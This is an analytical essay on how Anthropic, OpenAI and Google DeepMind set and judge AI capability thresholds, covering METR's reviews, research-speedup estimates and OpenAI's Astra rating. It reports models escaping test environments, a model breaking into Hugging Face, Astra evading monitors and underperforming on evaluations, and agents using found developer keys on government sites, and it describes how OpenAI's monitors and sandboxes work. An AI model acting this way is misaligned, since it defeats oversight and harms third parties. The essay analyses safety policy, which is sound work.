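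The best defense of Anthropic's decision is that the old threshold triggered the wrong safeguards at the wrong time. By Anthropic's account, a model that reached it probably could not have escaped, and the safeguards were mainly meant to stop thieves and malicious users. This justifies dropping the early threshold but not omitting a later one. Anthropic had sketched real-world replication as a higher level in 2023, and in 2024 it said replication might warrant attention at the checkpoint, but the thresholds it has added since then cover weapons, AI research and misalignment.

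### How far models have come

By early 2026, the 2023 test would have been a poor warning of replication. Anthropic was by then using subjective assessments instead of the checkpoint to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold, which suggests that they had already passed the checkpoint. Nobody concluded from this that the models could survive on their own, which supports Anthropic's view that it had set the original level too low.

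The evidence from cybersecurity is more worrying. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Another OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI cited both cases as reasons to strengthen containment throughout training. Axios reported in August that other leading labs also faced scrutiny over models that escaped their test environments.

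These abilities matter for two of the steps in replication, getting the weights out and getting hold of computers. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model could earn a steady income, or keep its copies running for weeks while server companies tried to remove them. A model could be excellent at breaking into computer systems and still have an $R$ well below 1.

Under the 2023 framework, a model that could copy itself out past OpenAI's own security would have been rated Critical for autonomy. OpenAI no longer has a separate threshold for this. The closest thing is a mention of hacking "OpenAI infrastructure" among the risks of Critical cyber capability. The current definition of replication also excludes any model that needs abilities from a tracked category to replicate, so a model that spreads by breaking into servers counts as a cybersecurity risk. That classification brings strong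 safeguards, as it did for Astra, but OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure how well a model can attack a system, not whether it could keep copies of itself running there afterward.

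## How companies decide that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether a model has reached one of their thresholds. For AI research and misalignment, their evidence comes mainly from test tasks, staff who use the models, and measurements of how fast the company's research is moving. At Anthropic, the test tasks became too easy to settle the question, so the company began to rely more on employees' opinions and estimates of research speed. Outsiders have disputed both kinds of evidence.

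### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, using "early warning evaluations" based on the company's threat scenarios. Staff give the model extra software and computing power so that the results reflect what someone could build with it.

Because a model can improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be close enough to the level that a later version could get there before the next assessment. As an invented example, suppose a level corresponds to 80 points on some test, and scores rise by 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 is just early enough. If scores instead rise by 20 points, a model that scores 69 could reach 89 before the next assessment, so the alert has to be at 60. Google reserves the right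 to test more often or move the alert if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that the model was strong enough in cybersecurity to have passed the early warning alert threshold, as Tech Policy Press reported.

After an alert, Google staff assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and how much risk it poses. They usually add safeguards, but they may instead move the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the level still distant. It is reasonable to adjust a threshold that triggers alerts too early, but the people adjusting it work for the company that wants to release the model, and outside experts take part only "as needed". The stealth level has no alert threshold, because Google sets alert thresholds only for Critical Capability Levels.

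For the AI research levels, Google may also use evidence of how much its own research has sped up. This has an advantage over a test, since a model can do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor tools, or do well and still be little use in everyday research. But the speedup can only be measured after it happens, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The assessment can also come late, because Google ties its main assessment to a model's external release, and a model can spend months helping with research inside a company before then.

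OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides tests into automated ones, which staff can run often, and "deep dives", such as studies with human experts. For the automated tests, OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then either decides whether the model has crossed it or asks for a deep dive. In its latest finding on AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, one level below Critical.

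Test results also depend on whether the model performs as well as it can. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

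### When Anthropic's tests became too easy

Tests of AI research skill are good for showing that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. A model that fails at tasks that take a junior researcher a few hours can't do that researcher's job. But a model that passes them all may or may not be able to, because the job also involves months of choosing problems and noticing mistakes.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, all of its AI research tests were close to saturation, meaning that the model scored near the maximum, according to a METR researcher quoted in a forum post by wunan. Anthropic also reported that heavy users' median estimate was that the model doubled their output, while their mean estimate was more than threefold. The researcher suspected that these figures were inflated, but saw very little evidence in Anthropic's account to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

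By February 10, 2026, when Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its entry-level researcher threshold, the judgment had become harder and more subjective. Anthropic dealt with the doubt by publishing a sabotage risk report on the model the same day, which was part of what crossing the threshold would have required. It had committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write such a report for every future model clearly more capable than that one. This was a good way to handle an uncertain case, because the company had to examine the danger whichever way it decided.

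METR, an outside organization, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. The first, a pilot, put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible", according to METR's summary (2025). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026).

Anthropic's February Risk Report covered the danger from automated research separately. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. The objections were specific:

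- Anthropic leaned on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.
- Anthropic counted one missing response as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

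The sample size matters even if everyone agrees. If a hypothetical company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them say no, up to 18% of the whole staff might still think it could, at 95% confidence. Asking more people doesn't help if they all misjudge the model in the same direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. Much of that evidence appeared after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have informed the release decision.

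METR's third objection turned out to be the most important, because the threshold Anthropic had adopted in February depended on how much AI sped up progress, which a survey about replacing people doesn't measure.

### Measuring the speedup from inside

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI contributes to its work, some of them in *When AI builds itself*. Tom's Hardware reported others. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions.

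| Measure | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code each engineer merges | 8 times the 2021–2025 amount | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% | Engineers still direct and review the work |
| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Covers only coding |
| Making training code run faster | About 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026 | One task with a clear score |
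| Employees' estimates of their own speedup | About 12x in October 2026 | Informal, with no check on the answers |

Anthropic itself says that the code figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR interpreted the same eightfold increase as a plausible gain of more than 2x for researchers. In April, Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research reasoned that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI but employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

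Even a correct productivity figure isn't a figure for progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides a simple model for converting one into the other. If researchers' labor and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, and the computing power stays the same, making labor $L$ times as productive speeds up algorithmic progress by $\sqrt{L}$. In Anthropic's example, where chips and algorithms each contribute 3x a year, only the algorithmic half speeds up, so the overall speed of progress is

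$$s = \frac{1 + \sqrt{L}}{2}.$$

A fourfold gain in labor productivity makes research 1.5 times as fast overall, a ninefold gain makes it twice as fast, and the twelvefold gain that employees estimated makes it about 2.2 times as fast. OpenAI's fivefold speed would require labor to be 81 times as productive. The model is crude, and Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so she estimates that sustaining a doubled pace would take a gain of perhaps 10x.

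The conversion shows why surveys are a poor way to decide whether this threshold has been crossed. Speedups of four times and twelve times fall on opposite sides of it, and employees can't reliably judge their own speedup that precisely.

### The August estimate of just under two

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, concluded that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also reported less confidence in the "low" rating for the risk from automated research.

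The private version of the report was less definite about the factor of two. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

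METR has the stronger argument. With an estimate of 1.97 and a wide margin of error, the true figure is almost as likely to be above two as below it. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, but that makes a figure above two only somewhat less likely. "Less than two" accurately reports the estimate but doesn't show how close the call was.

In its November 5 review of this part of the report, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not.

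Anthropic also had to work out how much of the speedup came from AI. In August it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it believed its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace since then. A new training technique can double the pace of progress on a benchmark without AI having done the research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

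### METR's measurement from outside

On the same day as its review, METR published a broader study of whether Anthropic was speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

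The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, going from 10 points a year to 19 would be a speedup of 1.9. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, and dated each model by when most employees could use it. With public releases alone, the change looks more like a single jump.

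| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers, not only Anthropic | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The third row has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the alternative analyses in the second row fit the data about equally well, so the data alone can't show whether the company is above or below 2.

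The estimated speedup has also changed depending on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Anthropic's earlier figures, which were at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9x. This didn't surprise Mowshowitz, but it did surprise others, including METR's own team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

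METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% matters because Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be

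$$1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.18$$

times the old one. Progress would then be 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is below the threshold. With the same 80% share, the overall speedup would have to reach about 2.7 to pass.

But the pace without AI could also have fallen, if ideas have become harder to find. The first comparison would then give more than 1.9, and the result would depend on Anthropic's other condition, that progress be twice as fast as the best sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much. METR warned that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 30% faster than METR's baseline, a speedup of 1.9 over the baseline would be a speedup of about 1.5 over that stretch.

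Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, read the findings as showing that the threshold had already been crossed. She treated the year before October 2025 as the normal pace and accepted METR's figure of "about twice", which is reasonable because METR based it partly on stronger evidence than the index. A stricter reader could conclude from the same report that Anthropic had not yet crossed it. Neither could check the underlying evidence to settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

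METR's table of withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted this information because it could speed up other developers. Even people who saw the evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

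METR's independence was limited in other ways. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One METR team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, so METR had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. METR also disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

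Its review of the August report's misalignment section was even more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

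The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a company has crossed one. METR had eleven weeks of access to a company's internal data, which few outsiders will ever get, and still ended up with a range from 1.3 to 3.

### A crossing based on forecasts

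In the end, Anthropic announced the crossing to investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and had to describe the risks to its business in a filing with the US securities regulator. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
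- On November 2, it added that it had failed to notice one in time before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It dropped the sentence about current models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated the day before that last version. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also didn't think the model was close to being able to replace all its research staff, which is the other way to meet the threshold. The system card and the filing are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the direction of the company's research, and the speed test lets Anthropic count progress that it expects.

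There is a good argument for acting on a forecast. Benchmark scores come from finished models, so they reflect research done months earlier. A company that waits for a clear trend in those scores will set its safeguards after the period they were meant for. Anthropic had just told investors that it had already missed one acceleration, so using a forecast was the more cautious choice.

A forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic's forecasts of future models' scores were among the material METR couldn't describe publicly. The company hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecast led it to conclude that it had crossed the threshold, but another company could use an equally private forecast of slower progress to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic's incentives were also mixed, since a warning that AI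 is speeding up its research may appeal to investors.

Anthropic also announced this in an odd way. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the safety documents could have missed it. Anthropic promised further reports.

### A threshold crossed while the risk stays low

Anthropic rates risk separately from deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, and the two judgments have often diverged during 2026.

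| Subject | Has the threshold been crossed? | Anthropic's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | No, but hard to rule out | Very low |
| Misalignment, some models (February) | Yes | Very low |
| Misalignment (August) | Yes, since February | Low |
| AI research, models as of July 15 | Not quite, in Anthropic's view. Plausibly, in METR's | Low |

In the two rows for misalignment, the rating changed while the threshold stayed crossed. In the February rows, Anthropic gave the same rating for a threshold it had crossed and for one it hadn't.

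Anthropic should, in part, want the risk to be low when it crosses the AI research threshold, because METR calls the threshold an early warning, and a warning that came only when the risk was high would be too late. But crossing the threshold is not a measure of danger. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe from automated research is 10 in a million per year when progress is 1.9 times as fast as normal, and 11 in a million at 2.1 times. The company has crossed the threshold only in the second case, but the risk is almost the same in both.

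Speed alone also doesn't show how closely people still check the research. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". That finding is better evidence of whether people could still catch a dangerous mistake than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

Risk can also stay low after a model crosses a weapons threshold, if the safeguards are good. But when a model can help a novice make a known weapon, the kind of harm to worry about is clear, whereas the harm from doubling the speed of AI research depends on what the faster research produces.

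Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low for the models that existed on July 15, whereas the November crossing is based on models that Anthropic expects to build. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

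## What a crossing triggers, and the case for using capability as the trigger

When Anthropic told investors in November that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, its policy didn't automatically require it to stop training. OpenAI's framework would require it to halt development if it found that a model had reached the top level for self-improvement, at least until it had written down the safeguards it needed. Google DeepMind would have to review how it used the model and how well it protected the weights, but it could go on training.

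### What each level requires

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, using RAND's five-step scale. It recommends stronger security for the two AI research levels, whose definitions include no harm, than for the three misuse levels (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). The misuse levels get security level "2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. The acceleration level for AI research gets security level 3, which adds measures to stop any one person from reaching the weights alone. The automation level gets security level 4, which also isolates the weights and strengthens the data centers.

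Google explains the difference by saying that someone who stole a model that speeds up AI research could use it to reach other dangerous capabilities. It doesn't go above level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from models built into a company's workflow, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. Instead of following these recommendations, Google may judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

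Before releasing a model at one of these levels, or using it internally for high-risk work, Google needs a safety case and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't need either for further development. Before finishing the review, Google could therefore train a successor to a model at the automation level, but it couldn't let the model run the research. The stealth level requires only the lighter periodic assessment, and Google recommends no particular security level for it.

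At the High level, OpenAI's requirements differ by category. In biology, a model needs security controls and safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, the table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists only security controls. At Critical, the rule for all three categories is to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

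The word "specified" makes this rule weaker than it sounds, because a company can specify a safeguard before building it. But the framework also requires that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI couldn't resume development just by publishing a list of safeguards.

Anthropic's policy relies mostly on disclosure and argument. The company must publish its analysis of the risk and have outsiders review the reports it publishes with redactions. Crossing the AI research threshold also triggers its conditional promise to delay, but that promise doesn't apply if a careless rival is close behind.

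| Level | Security | Before use or release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, stealth | Whatever Google judges adequate | Periodic assessment of remaining risk | Continues |
| Google DeepMind, AI research acceleration | Level 3 recommended | Safety case and decision on remaining risk | Continues |
| Google DeepMind, AI research automation | Level 4 recommended | Safety case and decision on remaining risk | Continues |
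| OpenAI, self-improvement High | High standard | Nothing specific to this category | Continues |
| OpenAI, self-improvement Critical | Not yet specified in the framework | Not yet specified in the framework | Halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Part of Anthropic's argument about risk | Published analysis, with outside review of redacted reports | Delay only under conditions that concern competitors |

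The companies' policies on when to halt development used to be more alike. In 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies set conditions for halting it if safeguards were insufficient.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer.

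This makes some sense for weapons, where a terrorist who can use an unprotected model gains little from a protected one. It makes much less sense for misalignment. If a rival's model sabotages the rival's safety tests, OpenAI's model doesn't become any less likely to sabotage OpenAI's. Google seems to recognize the difference, since it considers what other public models can do when it judges misuse safeguards but doesn't list this as a consideration for AI research and misalignment.

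### Four arguments for capability triggers

None of these AI research levels requires a company to estimate how much harm a model would do. There are good reasons to set a trigger this way, but there is a serious objection to each.

1. A company can observe a capability before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI learned how dangerous Astra could be by running it against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. The company didn't have to wait for a criminal to do the same. A footnote in its framework makes the general point that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

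The Hugging Face break-in complicates this argument because it happened during a capability test. Agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised another company's systems, so the test itself caused damage. Still, the damage was far below what OpenAI calls severe harm, and a company can reduce this danger by isolating its tests. A harm-based trigger would have required the same tests, plus an estimate of the harm that would follow.

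2. A company doesn't need a probability for something that has never happened. There is no record of AI systems taking over a research program and causing a catastrophe, so nobody can count how often it happens. People who disagree about the odds by a factor of a hundred can still agree that a model has found a new flaw in a browser.

But the company still has to consider the probability of disaster when it chooses a response. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $200 billion. It pays for itself only if the disaster has at least a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 50 would buy it, and someone who puts it at 1 in 5,000 wouldn't. If the safeguard cost $2 million, the break-even chance would be 1 in 50,000 and both would buy it. The argument therefore works well for cheap precautions and badly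 for expensive ones, such as stopping a training run.

3. The level of danger stays separate from the safeguards. If "Critical" described the risk left after safeguards, OpenAI could have dropped the label once it had added enough monitoring. Because the label describes an ability, Astra keeps it, and anyone reading about a problem with the monitoring can see why it matters.

The drawback is that readers learn little from the label about the product people actually use. A company can fix this by also publishing a judgment on the remaining risk. OpenAI did so for Astra, but it only stated that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and did not estimate how much risk was left.

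4. One trigger can cover many paths to harm. Good security protects a model's weights from a terrorist group, a rival state and the model itself, if it tries to copy itself out. Google notes that these protections generally help against misuse and against the risks from AI research, so a company doesn't have to know which danger it will face.

Many other safeguards depend on how a harm would come about. OpenAI chooses safeguards by listing the ways a severe harm could happen, finding a safeguard for each, and deciding how well it has to work. Evaluators can list very few such ways for self-improvement, which may be why the High level for self-improvement requires only security. Supporters can reply that monitoring is general too, since OpenAI's monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the model is working on. But a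 model that quietly did poor safety research might not trigger any of these monitors.

The arguments for using capability as the trigger are strongest for deciding when to start paying attention and for adopting protections that are useful almost regardless of what goes wrong. They are weaker as reasons for choosing a particular amount of protection.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

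Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in any category. The rating was for cybersecurity, but the halt rule is the same for self-improvement, so the case shows how OpenAI applies it.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August 7 | Paused Astra activities that fell short of stricter security controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical |
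| August 18 | Announced that its largest planned training run was still on hold | The break-in and the evidence about Astra |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra | |
| Late September | Paused training of its latest models | Agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites |
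| September 28 | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Concern about unauthorized behavior |

Development slowed but didn't halt. Some Astra training and evaluations continued in August because they already met the new requirements, and OpenAI also carried on with smaller-scale training. The formal rating on September 1 didn't stop any work, since the large run had restarted four days earlier.

Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from September 1, OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and didn't need to halt. If it applied from August 7, OpenAI probably should have stopped all development of Astra, because it spent the following weeks still defining the new requirements. OpenAI has reported treating models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were, which favors the earlier date. Its announcements on August 7, August 18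 and September 1 don't mention the halt rule.

A complete halt might not have been better, because OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, and that work needs the model to run. But a company that thinks a partial halt is wiser should write that into its rule, so that outsiders can tell whether it followed the rule.

OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after it first couldn't rule out that a model had reached that level, and it rated Astra Critical while the old version was still in force.

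### The safeguards OpenAI specified

On August 7, OpenAI listed these safeguards: isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. By August 18 it had added that software that executes code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and that one compromised program shouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

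The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text that a model produces at a time, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

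For Astra's release, OpenAI considered two paths to severe cyber harm: malicious users and a misaligned model. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get around its restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

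OpenAI built a misalignment test based on the Hugging Face incident, giving the models very hard tasks and leaving exploitable weaknesses in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to exploit them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI was still right to put stronger safeguards on Astra, the more capable attacker, because a model's tendencies can change.

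The second layer of protection also has a gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It could also deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, Astra triggered the requirement for more monitoring and was harder to monitor than Sol.

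It is hard to judge from the refusal rate whether the safeguards were enough. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the attempts, about a fifth of Sol's 41%, and other safeguards should catch some of the attempts Astra doesn't refuse. Whether this reduction is enough depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does, and OpenAI hasn't published estimates of these for Astra.

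### From thresholds to standing requirements

OpenAI's late-September pause was a response to its agents' behavior, not to a new capability threshold. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys and used them to access government data, which turned out to be public. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

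Two days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This was a judgment about how the model tended to behave, because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the delay, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They would need it whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify this practice.

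OpenAI's training safety guidelines have more specific triggers than the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, a team member outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report. The senior leaders who review the case, including the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and OpenAI needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new security flaw undermines the case.

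It is much easier to verify that an alert went unanswered than that a model is a superhuman research agent, and doing so doesn't depend on a forecast or on anyone's opinion of how fast research is moving. But an unanswered alert would be a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because a model that is good enough at evading monitors won't set off the alert. The two types of trigger would work better together than either would alone.

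In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The groups started more than ten weeks after Astra's release, so their findings couldn't have informed it.

Astra is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a model reached Critical for self-improvement. OpenAI could make Astra refuse to write attacks and still sell it for everything else. A model at Critical for self-improvement would be dangerous because it did AI research, and its main user would be OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes building an automated AI researcher in the company's first goal, along with finding ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. The halt rule would therefore stop OpenAI just as it reached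 something it had set out to build, when it would be most tempted to read "specified" generously.

OpenAI now supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. This is also a capability threshold, but its purpose is clearer than that of a fivefold speedup because it refers to whether people keep control.

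### Anthropic after its determination

Anthropic took its own steps in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

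The policy didn't dictate the delay, although the announcement came 20 days after Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Amodei says that he wants time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He presents the steps as a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in five principles for AI legislation. One of these is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is also the danger the threshold is about.

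The idea of slowing down also predated the determination. Condon reported in September that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The determination may have made the delay easier to justify inside the company, but the public record doesn't show that it caused the delay.

Of the three steps, the 14-day wait fits the threshold best, because it delays using a finished model to speed up work on the next one. If Anthropic had a new frontier model every 10 weeks (an invented figure), the wait would take up a fifth of each cycle. Progress would slow by less than a fifth, because staff could still use the previous model. The wait is useful only if someone tests the new model during it.

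Amodei still considers a full stop both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is about harm, though it is very broad, and the capability threshold doesn't help decide when it is met.

### Are the safeguards proportionate to the danger?

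Google's framework states that safeguards should be "proportionate with expected impact of a model's risk", balancing safety with innovation. Expected impact means how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but the framework's levels for AI research include neither.

Google nevertheless has a sensible ranking, with stronger security for automation than for acceleration, and stronger security for both than for cyberattacks. It based this ranking on rough, non-numerical estimates of how severe the harm could be. Google argues that exceptional security is justified at the automation level because a stolen model could lead to catastrophe. For cyberattacks, it argues that society could adapt and that higher security would hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. Google therefore uses capability to decide when safeguards apply and informal reasoning about harm to decide how strong they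 should be.

OpenAI's levels for self-improvement don't have this second step. The gap between High and Critical is so wide that the same security controls cover everything from modest help to a fourfold speedup, and the next requirement is to halt development. If the danger grows with the speed of research, as OpenAI's explanation implies, the safeguards should grow with it. An intermediate level could require, for example, a safety case for each large training run.

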